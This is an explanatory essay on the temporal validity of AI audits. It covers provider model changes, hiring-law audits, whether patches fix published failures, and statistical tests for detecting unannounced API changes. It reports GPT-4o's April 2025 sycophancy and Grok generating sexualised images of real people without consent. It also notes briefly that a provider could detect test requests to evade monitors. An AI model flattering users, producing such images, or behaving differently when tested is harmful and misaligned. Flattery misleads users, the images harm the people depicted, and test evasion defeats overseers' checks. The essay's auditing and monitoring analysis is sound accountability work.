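Some providers promise more in their documentation. Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy* rules out silent updates to standard models, except through aliases. Microsoft, which Facchini did not examine, says that the weights of standard models on its cloud service are fixed. It normally sets a model's retirement date at launch, 18 months ahead, and its schedule listed 14 October 2026 for the same GPT-4.1 snapshot. An auditor who knows the retirement date can work out whether a result can apply for a full year, which is possible only if the audit takes place in the model's first six months. Microsoft also reserves the right to retire a model early over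 security or compliance problems.

### What the evidence is attached to

Facchini uses "temporal validity" to mean the period during which an audit result still correctly describes what the audited model name returns. His theory of what determines this period, which he calls evidence anchoring, depends on two things.

First, the audited property may belong to one model or to a whole class of models. A fault introduced by a bad training run would belong to that one model. A preference for elite universities seems to belong to the class, perhaps because the models all learned from similar text about which founders investors had backed. Second, the organisation accountable for the system may control when it changes, or someone else may.

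A conventional audit works when a company runs its own model and checks it for a fault specific to that model, because the company knows when it has changed the model and can test it again. Facchini considers the opposite case, where an outside provider controls the model and the bias is common to the whole class of models. The bias persists from one model to the next, but the audit describes only one model. Once the provider changes that model, the audit no longer applies, and neither the audit nor the model's answers would show this.

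His data fit this account but are not a strong test of it. He acknowledges that he worked out the theory and most of the hypotheses after collecting the first two rounds of data. The claim that evidence expires is also easy to confirm, because it predicts only that some of the nine effects will differ, in either direction, and with 5,400 answers from each model a difference somewhere is likely. The persistence of the bias is more informative, because a new generation of models could easily have lost it. Even so, all the evidence comes from one author and one invented task, and it covers only the case of a shared bias in a provider's model, so the rest of the theory is untested.

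Facchini's definition also leaves out audits that go out of date without an update to the system. *AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that the grocery delivery company Instacart used to suggest replacements for out-of-stock products. In March 2020 its accuracy fell from 93% to 61% because customers' shopping habits had changed suddenly in the pandemic. Nobody had updated the algorithm, but the earlier assessment no longer described how well it worked.

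### A year under New York's law

According to NYC DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), Local Law 144 requires employers and employment agencies to make sure that someone has audited a tool before they use it. The law firm Perkins Coie says the audit must be no more than one year old when the tool is used. The provider of the underlying model need not be involved.

Suppose an employer had built a hiring tool on Gemini 3.7 Flash and an auditor had tested the tool on 14 September 2026, the day Facchini tested that model. The employer could have cited the audit until September 2027. But according to Google's changelog, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October, 24 days after the test, so from then on the audit no longer described the model in use.

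The switch could have mattered for hiring, where bias audits look at sex and race. Both Gemini models favoured female founders in Facchini's test, with an effect of 0.25 for the older model in September and 0.47 for the newer one in October. An audit of gender bias in GPT-4.1 would have stayed roughly accurate for the year, since the model's preference for women was 0.18 in 2025, 0.22 a year later and 0.18 five weeks after that. These figures come from investment decisions, and a hiring tool built on the same models might behave differently.

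The way a provider retires a model also affects whether the employer notices. When Mistral or Anthropic retires a model, requests for it return an error, and the employer has to act. After Google's redirect, the tool would have kept working and the employer might not have noticed. Customers of Microsoft's standard service can either accept automatic upgrades or turn them off and let the tool stop working when the model is retired.

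According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), New York City's law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other judgements, including human ones. A recruiter who treats a model's score as one of several equally weighted factors may not need an audit. The firm expects stricter enforcement after the State Comptroller criticised how the city had applied the law.

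### Auditing more models, or auditing more often

One of Facchini's remedies is to audit a provider's successive models together. If several generations show the same bias, a regulator has reason to expect it in the current one, and the finding doesn't lapse each time the provider retires a model. This evidence is probably enough for a regulator deciding which problems to look for.

A class-wide result is less useful for deciding whether a particular employer's tool is acceptable. The size of the bias varied widely between models, and DeepSeek's bias moved from the amount to the funding decision. A class-wide result would also be unfair to a provider that had fixed the problem. A verdict on language models in general would hide the fact that GPT-5.6 Sol showed little or no bias on some pitches.

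The other remedy is to repeat the audit whenever the model changes, instead of once a year. Facchini suggests that a retirement notice, a redirect or a change in the version information sent with an answer should prompt a new test. Under this approach, an employer using Gemini 3.7 Flash would have needed a new audit in October 2026, while one whose model had not changed could have kept its old result.

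A rule based on announcements works well for product drift, because providers usually date their retirements and redirects. Version drift is harder to catch this way. Facchini found that changes to the way a provider serves the same model mostly go undated, and Claude Fable 5.1's results changed while the version name returned with each answer stayed the same. The rule would have missed that change. Some scheduled testing therefore still seems necessary, perhaps a short version of the audit every few weeks and a full one if the results change.

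Brecker and colleagues interviewed 26 experts in 2022 and heard similar advice. The experts thought that systems that change need continuous reassessment, but that this is possible only to a limited extent. A deployer's work would include testing every outcome that matters, since a bias can move from one outcome to another, and recording how each test was done.

Facchini had saved his files from 2025, so he could rule out a change in his prompts as the reason for GPT-4.1's different answers. But he had not saved the model name that the server returned with each answer, and OpenAI's usage history no longer went back that far, so his only evidence that GPT-4.1 gave the 2025 answers is the code he used to request them.

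## Does patching an exposed failure answer the critics or remove their evidence?

Unlike Facchini, journalists and ordinary users rarely test a model thousands of times. They usually publish a single bad answer, which the company may fix within days. Critics complain that companies can fix the published examples without fixing the underlying weakness.

### Gary Smith and GPT-3

Gary Smith, an economist at Pomona College, made this complaint about OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2022. In January he had published some of the model's sillier answers in *Chatbots* (2022). For example, he had asked four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed and got contradictory answers, including a question about whether he had a TV. When he asked twice more on 18 March, he got sensible advice against it both times.

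Smith then made up new questions. GPT-3 said that a banana was easier to catch than an angry cat because bananas are smaller, and that a box was easier to catch because boxes are larger. The next day it gave good reasons for both answers. It also stopped evading the question of whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat. Smith had read that OpenAI used about 40 contractors to label training data. In Mind Matters' *The AI Illusion* (2022), he concluded that they were probably writing better answers by hand. His evidence was that GPT-3 became evasive again when he asked whether a box or a match was better for starting a fire.

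An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, telling Katyanna Quach of The Register that the company did not hire copywriters to edit generated answers. Smith accepted that he had been mistaken but still could not explain why GPT-3 had repeated one answer all day on 18 March and a different one all day on 19 March.

Another user found a likely explanation by trying Smith's questions on two versions of the model. The older text-davinci-001 gave answers like those of 18 March, and the newer text-davinci-002 gave answers like those of 19 March. Smith had probably switched models without noticing. On 28 March GPT-3 again gave an evasive answer to one of the questions it had answered well on the 19th, which would be strange if a contractor had written the good answer.

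Rewording a question was a sensible way to look for a narrow patch, but Smith asked the reworded version only on 19 March. Without an answer to it from the day before, he couldn't tell whether GPT-3 had improved on that question too.

The blogger Scott Alexander ran a similar check for hand-written fixes in *My Bet*. He gave a newer version of GPT-3 the prompts that Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, had published as failures, and paired each with a new prompt that tested the same idea. He found no sign that OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand. One new prompt per idea is a small test, but the result counts against the simplest form of the accusation.

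### Telling a narrow patch from a general fix

A critic can test how far a fix extends by rerunning the published prompts and then trying new cases of the same kind. The critic also needs pre-fix results for the new cases, which can come from testing them before the fix and keeping them private, or from running them on an old snapshot if the provider still offers one.

In a hypothetical case, a critic publishes 20 prompts that made a chatbot give dangerous medical advice. The critic also tested 200 similar prompts without publishing them, and the chatbot failed on 90 (45%). After the provider announces a fix, the critic reruns all the prompts. The chatbot passes on 19 of the 20 published prompts but still fails on 80 (40%) of the unpublished ones.

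The patch was narrow. If it had worked as well on the private prompts as on the published ones, failures on the private prompts would have dropped from 90 to about 5. Someone who tried only the published prompts would think the provider had solved 95% of the problem.

It is less clear whether the patch helped at all with the private prompts. If the critic treats the two runs as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the change ranges from a rise of about 5 percentage points to a fall of about 15. By the standard Kaplan used, detecting a five-point fall would take about 1,500 private prompts in each run.

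Comparing the results prompt by prompt can give a clearer answer. Suppose 15 prompts changed from fail to pass and 5 from pass to fail. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If 50 had improved and 40 had worsened, the net improvement would be the same, but chance would produce such a split about a third of the time. But the provider's servers received the private prompts during the first run, so the provider could have trained on them. A cautious critic could use 200 new prompts written in the same way for the second run, though the comparison would be less precise.

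Chance can also make a prompt look fixed when the model hasn't changed. Critics publish prompts they have seen fail, but if 20 of those prompts each failed only half the time, about ten would seem fixed on a single rerun. A critic therefore needs to run each prompt several times before publishing it.

A patch can also be too broad. A filter that blocked every question about medicines would pass all the tests above but make the chatbot useless to patients. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks for both faults. The researchers collected 400 prompts that had drawn harmful answers from open models. For each one, they generated 19 variants with the same harmful purpose, such as paraphrases and translations, and 10 harmless prompts that shared its structure or key words.

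They then tested four methods that change a model's internal activity while it runs. Some patches that blocked most of the harmful variants also made the model refuse many of the harmless prompts. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed, so a provider that checked only general benchmarks could have missed the damage. Commercial providers may patch their models in other ways, so these results are weak evidence of how often their fixes go wrong.

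Other research on repairing models gives mixed results. *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs* (2025) reports that repairs to code-writing models often generalise less well than intended. In one case, two repair methods corrected a wrong word in a command but introduced a new error earlier in the same command. In *Mind the Gaps* (2026), Gu, Zhang and colleagues had more success with models that kept using outdated versions of software libraries. Their method still did better than the alternatives on test prompts phrased in a way it had not seen, and it had little effect on unrelated code in the larger models.

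Providers can also patch the software around a model. *Harness-R1* (2026) describes patches that a model wrote after seeing ten failures by an AI agent. On average, these patches improved the agent's results on other tasks. A quick patch made in response to a few published failures can therefore fix more than those failures.

### What happened to the companies that auditors named

Facial analysis provides some of the best evidence that public criticism leads to real fixes. In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested services from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii for an audit called Gender Shades, measuring how accurately they classified photographs of members of parliament as men or women. The services misclassified women with darker skin far more often than men with lighter skin.

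Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not named (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each service's highest and lowest group error rates.

| Company | Named in first audit | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
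| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates fell too.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos suggests that being named made a difference but doesn't prove it, because nobody had run the same test on those two companies in 2017. They may also have been improving, from a worse starting point.

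The named companies could also have tuned their services to the test. Buolamwini and Gebru had not given them the photographs, but the published paper had enough detail for a company to rebuild the set. IBM tested its new service on its own replica and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%, so a company's own retest of a published failure may not be a fair check on the fix.

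In October 2019, Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested Microsoft, Amazon and a third company, Clarifai, on a new set of photographs of 80 celebrities (*Saving Face*, 2020). In gender classification, the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups was 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, which had updated its service after *Actionable Auditing* named it. The gap was 19.1 points for Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered. Celebrity photographs may be easier to classify than those of politicians, but Clarifai's result on the same pictures suggests that this doesn't explain the small gaps at the other two companies. Microsoft's and Amazon's fixes seem to have worked on faces in general.

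The fixes did not extend to every task. In age estimation, Microsoft's and Amazon's services had gaps of about 29 points, and both did worst on darker-skinned women. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may encourage companies to fix only the tasks that auditors test. Their data can't show whether this happened, since nobody had measured the age gaps before the audits. Still, the same update can look general when critics test it on new faces and narrow when they test it on new tasks.

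### ChatGPT's flattery

In April 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had begun to praise them for almost anything. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o, the model behind it, on 24 and 25 April. The new version also encouraged users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

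The same user could therefore have used three different systems in less than a week. A screenshot from those days without a date and time can't show which one produced the answer.

OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have favoured agreeable answers. It had not tested for sycophancy before the launch. Some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a small trial with users went well, and the company released the update. It also admitted that it had said too little about the changes in its release notes and promised to announce even subtle updates in future.

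Willison (2025), who had called an earlier statement from OpenAI "relatively thin", welcomed the longer account. Outsiders could confirm parts of it, because they had screenshots of the flattery and could see that ChatGPT had become less effusive. They had to take OpenAI's word for the cause, the internal tests and the testers' warnings, although the company had little reason to invent details that made it look careless.

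It is less clear whether the rollback solved the problem. A CNN (2025) journalist asked ChatGPT afterwards whether she was a god, and it answered that no evidence supported this in a literal sense. One prompt is weak evidence, particularly because sycophantic models can change their answers with small changes in wording, as an expert told Fortune (2025). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, asked what a test for sycophancy would have shown if OpenAI had run one. Outsiders can no longer run such a test on the April version because OpenAI has withdrawn it.

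A rollback also restores whatever faults the old version had, and Kirgis and colleagues still found harmful behaviour in GPT-4o that October.

### Grok's prompts and pictures

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on Musk's social network X. In May 2025 it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and began publishing Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. In July, after Grok had praised Adolf Hitler on X, readers of the prompts could see that xAI had deleted a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

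This gave outsiders a dated record of the exact wording that changed, which OpenAI did not provide in its account of its own system-prompt change. But xAI later attributed the July posts to a code update, separate from the model, that had been active for 16 hours. Readers could not confirm that explanation from the published prompts or check that those prompts matched what the servers were using.

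A larger scandal began in late December 2025, when users on X asked Grok to undress people in photographs. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) estimated that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, at least 1.8 million of them sexualised images of women.

xAI responded in stages. According to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), it first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, while the separate Grok app stayed open to everyone. On 14 January it announced measures to stop "the Grok account" from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, as Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported. That wording covers Grok's public account on X, though readers could easily have taken it to cover the chatbot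 everywhere.

The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes how nine Reuters reporters tested the Grok chatbot with clothed photographs of themselves and one another. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, often after being warned that the person was vulnerable or had not consented. On 27 and 28 January, it did so for 29 of 43. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly identical prompts. The reporters also found that Grok's public account was no longer producing as many sexualised images, so xAI had fixed the most visible part of its service but left the same ability available in the chatbot.

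The rate fell from 82% to 67% between the two batches. A difference that large would occur by chance about one time in ten even if Grok had not changed, so it is weak evidence of a further fix. Reuters asked X and xAI what they had changed between the batches and got no answer. The refusals also show little about how any safeguard worked. Grok failed to produce the requested image 24 times across both batches, but it called the request inappropriate only seven times. In other cases it gave an error message, did not reply or made pictures of someone else.

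### Fixing quickly without losing the evidence

A company that learns of a dangerous failure should fix it rather than leave it in place for critics to study. At the time of the GPT-4o update, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Changing the system prompt on a Sunday night protected many of them sooner than a careful retraining could have. Even a narrow patch can prevent a lot of harm, because people learn from the publicity which prompt works and may be most likely to copy that one. xAI's restrictions left the chatbot able to make the images, but they seem to have sharply reduced the number posted publicly on X.

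Fast patching is therefore a safety benefit, however a court later treats the fix, but it also means critics need to take more care to record a failure properly before reporting it. They should save the exact prompt and any earlier messages, the date and time, the settings, the product or API they used, and the model name or version. For ChatGPT, they should also note whether its memory of past conversations was on, since OpenAI found that memory sometimes made the flattery worse. Smith had saved his prompts, dates and answers, but also recording the model name would probably have settled his dispute with OpenAI at once.

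Critics should also save every output from repeated tests, including the good ones. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) describes a good example from 2020, when Davis and Marcus ran 157 tests on GPT-3, trying almost all of their examples at two different settings. They reported 71 successes, 16 flawed answers and 70 failures. Anyone who reruns their prompts can tell whether a newer model has improved overall or only on the worst examples.

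Private prompts are harder to trust because readers can't see whether the critic chose them fairly or changed them later. The critic can show that the prompts didn't change by publishing a hash of the prompt file at the start and the file itself after the retest.

A critic who has saved the evidence can warn the company before going public. The Gender Shades auditors finished testing in May 2017 and sent their paper to the three companies that December, about seven weeks before the press reported it. IBM had results from an updated service ready when the study came out, and Buolamwini presented them alongside the original findings.

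## Can outsiders detect an unannounced change?

Critics can save evidence before a fix only if they already suspect a problem. When a provider changes a model without saying so, outsiders have little evidence of the change except the model's answers. Researchers have developed statistical tests for such changes, and some are cheap enough for one person to monitor hundreds of services every hour.

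All of these tests compare answers to the same prompts collected on two dates and check whether both sets could have come from the same probability distribution. If P gives the chance of every possible answer to a prompt on the first date and Q gives it on the second, the null hypothesis is that P = Q for every prompt. The tester rejects it if a difference as large as the observed one would rarely occur by chance. The tester doesn't have to judge whether an answer is correct, so the prompt can be as simple as a single letter.

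### Why identical requests get different answers

An outsider can't detect a change just by sending the same prompt twice and comparing the answers, because even an unchanged model's answers are partly random. The model scores every possible next token, and the service turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the service should always pick the highest-scoring token.

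In practice, a model's answers to the same prompt vary even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three digits, 1,000 plus 4 rounds back to 1,000, and so does adding another 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and batch size affects the order of the additions. Other people's requests can therefore slightly change the scores the model computes for your prompt.

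When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in the scores can switch which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too. Thinking Machines sent the same request to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, according to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026). The answers first diverged about 103 tokens in. All 1,000 answers were identical when the code added numbers in the same order regardless of batch size.

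If a provider used such code, changes would be much easier to spot, but the model would run somewhat more slowly. Until providers do this, testers have to measure the normal variation, as Kaplan did with his null tests, and look for larger differences.

### Comparing whole answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the text of complete answers. Its main experiments used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, and about ten answers per prompt from each of two sources. For any two answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which both have the same token. It averages this count over pairs of answers from the first source (*a*), pairs from the second (*b*), and pairs with one answer from each (*c*). The test statistic is *a* + *b* − 2*c*.

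If the sources are the same, the three averages should be about equal and the statistic close to zero. Suppose two answers match at an average of 20% of positions when both come from the first source, 23% when both come from the second, and 20% when one comes from each. The statistic is then 0.20 + 0.23 − (2 × 0.20), or 0.03.

A permutation test can show whether 0.03 is more than noise. The tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the statistic, repeating the process many times. If 1% of the random splits give a value of 0.03 or more, the p-value is 0.01.

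In simulations, this method had a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it caught a typical change about three times in four. The changes included quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to its text. Detection rates varied widely between models. The test always detected 8-bit quantization of Llama-3 70B, but it detected the same change to Llama-3.1 8B only 8% of the time, hardly more often than it raised false alarms.

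In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models (an endpoint is one model as offered by one company). Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints, including all of Perplexity's, gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. On the study's measure of distance between outputs, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's by 0.03, about as much as Llama-3 8B differs from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Together AI's endpoints all passed. Gao's colleague Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, which he discloses. The team has published its code and data.

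Because Meta's weights are public, the team could tell which endpoints differed from the original model. Outsiders cannot do this for a closed model. They can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones, which can show that the answers changed but not which version, if either, the provider evaluated for safety.

### Tracking the probabilities behind one token

Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely next tokens. This list shows how likely up to 20 tokens were, rather than only which token the service drew. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use the list to detect changes by sending the letter "x" and asking for one token back.

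The numbers fluctuate between requests, so they take several responses from each date and average each token's log-probability. If a token is missing from one response's list, they give it the lowest value on that list. The statistic *S* is the average absolute difference across all *n* tokens:

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a<sub>i</sub>* − *b<sub>i</sub>*|

Here *a<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>i</sub>* are the averages for token *i* on the two dates. If three tokens move from −0.70, −0.90 and −2.50 to −0.76, −0.82 and −2.54, the absolute differences are 0.06, 0.08 and 0.04, and *S* is 0.06. A permutation test like the one above, with responses in place of whole answers, then gives the p-value.

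An unrelated prompt like "x" can reveal a change because fine-tuning and quantization usually alter all of a model's weights, at least slightly.

To compare detection methods, Chauvin and colleagues took five open models with up to 8 billion parameters and made 58 altered versions of each. They altered the models by fine-tuning them on as little as one example, deleting a share of the weights, or adding random noise. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a method gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect method. One rival method used 100 algebra questions from the MMLU benchmark.

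| Method | AUC | Cost per year | Smallest share of deleted weights it reliably detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 | 1 in 16 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 | 1 in 2 |

The costs assume that the tester sends each method's prompts once an hour at GPT-4.1's prices. Log-probability tracking takes one request an hour, and the tester needs several hours of requests to make a comparison. The margins of error for the top two AUC scores overlap, so log-probability tracking may not be more accurate overall than the algebra questions, but it is far cheaper. An earlier project ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

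Chauvin and colleagues designed the benchmark as well as the winning method, and they deliberately made many of the changes small. This put Model Equality Testing at a disadvantage, since Gao and colleagues had mostly tried it on larger changes. All three methods had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer parameters. In one small model, a single step of LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

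### Prompts with two tied answers

Most APIs don't return log-probabilities. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking for "border inputs", which are prompts where two tokens are tied as the model's most likely first token.

Such prompts are useful because a low temperature magnifies small changes in the tokens' scores. When two tokens lead the rest, the probability of the favoured one is 1/(1 + e<sup>−*d*/*T*</sup>), where *d* is the gap between their scores and *T* is the temperature. Suppose the tokens are tied at a probability of 0.5 each, and an update moves their scores apart by 0.05. At temperature 1, the favoured token's probability rises to 0.512, and a tester would need about 25,000 answers from each version to detect the change by the standard Kaplan used. At temperature 0.01, it rises to 0.993, and ten answers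 would usually be enough. The new version would probably give the same token all ten times, which the old version would do only about once in 500 tries.

On an ordinary prompt, low temperature instead hides small changes. If one token leads by 1 and the update cuts its lead to 0.95, its probability at temperature 0.01 is practically 1 both before and after, so the change is invisible. Chauvin and colleagues prove that this pattern is general and call it a phase transition. As the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for detecting a small change falls to zero if one token leads, but grows without limit for almost any small change to the weights if two or more tokens are tied for the lead.

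Exact ties between the top-scoring answers are common, even though in theory they should almost never happen. This is probably because computers round the scores and server noise blurs small gaps. To find ties, the tester sends very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps any that get more than one answer. The tester then collects 50 reference answers to each of five such prompts, and three new answers to each at every later check. If the prompts that used to get two answers now get only one, the model has probably changed.

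One prompt would be too few to detect a change reliably. When a model is equally likely to produce either of two tokens, three samples will all match a quarter of the time even if nothing has changed. All five prompts would produce matching samples by chance only about once in a thousand checks.

On an extended version of the same benchmark, border inputs reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best competing method that used only text, a version of Model Equality Testing run at temperature zero, reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

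The researchers then searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. With 1,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one on 73% of the endpoints. Using 2,000 prompts raised this to 76%, and paying for some models to reason before answering raised it to 78%. They could not search two endpoints because the service hid the model's reasoning, including the first token it produced. They chose cheap endpoints, so the success rate could be lower for the most expensive models, where hidden reasoning may be a bigger obstacle.

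### What monitoring has found

In 2025, the researchers who developed log-probability tracking used it to monitor 189 endpoints from ten companies every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Nobody outside the companies knew when real changes had happened, so the researchers used a strict rule to avoid false alarms. They counted a suspected change only if the statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint and *S* was above 1. An *S* of 1 corresponds to token probabilities rising or falling by a factor of about 2.7, so they would have missed many smaller changes.

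Repeated testing requires a rule to limit false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every hour, would raise about 438 false alarms a year on a model that never changed.

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because most of the monitored endpoints served such models. But the rates differed too. The endpoints of OpenAI and xAI, which serve their own closed models, had one suspected change in a combined 9.7 years of observation, compared with 36 in 33 years for the other companies' endpoints. Although an open model's weights are public and fixed, many companies host them, and each can quantize them or change the software.

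None of the suspected changes were at OpenAI, where the team monitored 19 endpoints. This is good evidence that OpenAI made no large changes to those models in that period, but smaller ones are still possible. For example, GPT-4.1's answers to Facchini's prompts changed over a year. OpenAI sends a code called system_fingerprint with some answers to identify the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes over two months from six model names. They concluded that none of the names, including dated snapshots, had a configuration stable enough for the code to identify what someone had tested. This is compatible with the monitoring result, because a new configuration doesn't necessarily produce noticeably different answers.

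Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the companies about the changes detected by mid-2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Public records occasionally confirm a detected change. In a separate run, the border-input team monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's changelog for 29 January 2026, when the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one.

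Other monitoring shows that a model's stability can depend heavily on which company hosts it. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that sends each endpoint about 800 short requests every few hours and publishes the results. In November 2025 it tracked the model Kimi K2 at several companies. The answers stayed consistent throughout at Moonshot, which made the model, while nearly every check at DeepInfra registered a change. An endpoint like DeepInfra's is perhaps better described as always unstable than as changing repeatedly, and a researcher who used it for a month-long experiment would have trouble interpreting the results.

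### Anthropic's faults in 2025

A change can go unexplained for weeks even when users notice it, as happened with the faults at Anthropic in August and September 2025. Users began complaining about Claude in early August. Anthropic opened an investigation late that month, after complaints became more frequent, and eventually found three overlapping causes.

The first fault, in routing, began on 5 August, and Anthropic deployed a fix 30 days later, on 4 September. By then, about 30% of Claude Code users had had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The second began on 25 August, when a misconfiguration made some models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or make obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic reversed it on 2 September. The company dealt with the third, the compiler bug, on 4 September for one model and 12 September for another. *Model output quality*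 (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, records on 12 September that the company had found the causes and acted on each.

Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that went wrong. Because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, the complaints looked like random variation.

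An outside monitor that compared wording would have had an advantage, because it can register a strange token even when the model recovers. But when the routing fault affected only 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, a monitor that sent one request an hour would have reached the wrong server about once every five days, too rarely to change an average noticeably. It might have detected the fault in late August, when the rate peaked. Because the routing was sticky, it could also have reached a faulty server early and raised the alarm within days, or never reached one.

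Detection would also have depended on the platform. On Amazon's service, the routing fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests and the stray characters did not appear, so someone monitoring Claude there would probably have reported no problem.

Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users. It also asked users to keep reporting problems, because their reports had helped to isolate the faults.

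### What an alarm leaves open

Detecting a change doesn't identify its cause. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor detected a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. In one of the 37 cases from the log-probability study, the tokens had changed but their probabilities hadn't, probably because of a trivial change in how the service displayed the tokens.

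An alarm also does not show whether the change matters to users. Gao and colleagues compared how much the wording of endpoints' outputs differed with the gap in their scores on a programming test. The correlation was only moderate, and differences in wording accounted for about 39% of the variation in the score gap. A regulator that treated every alarm as a sign of worse performance would often be wrong.

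The tests can also miss changes that matter. A safety filter that blocked more medical questions would not affect the answer to "x". A setting that made answers shorter probably would not either, because the first token could stay the same. Leshin and colleagues' monitor detected most of their deliberate changes at the next check, but it needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

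Testers also depend on providers for access. When Chauvin and colleagues sent requests through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to hundreds of models, only 23% of the endpoints that responded returned log-probabilities. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models used through OpenRouter, which ruled out the one-token version of the test, though OpenAI's own API still allowed it. All of these methods use APIs, so they can't detect a change that affects only a chat app.

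Methods that need only text avoid some of these problems. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask models to make simple choices, such as picking a letter, number or colour, and compare how often each option comes up. These frequencies differ between models, and five such questions asked 50 times each were usually enough to tell apart 16 recent models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048. The researchers designed the test to catch resellers that substitute a cheaper model, by comparing the reseller's answers with those from the official service. For some models, the test also flagged minor changes of settings, which it can't distinguish from a substitution.

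A provider could try to hide a change by recognising test requests and treating them differently, though it would risk giving inconsistent answers elsewhere. To find out what changed, outsiders usually need information from the provider, such as a dated log entry or attestation.

Someone also has to start collecting the model's answers before the change happens, and the checks can't date the change more precisely than the interval between them. At $2.20 a year, hourly checks are cheap for an organisation that relies on an audit, and they can show within hours or days that the audit may need repeating. The organisation would still have to repeat the full audit to find out whether the property it cares about had changed.

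## Can an audit say anything about versions that do not exist yet?

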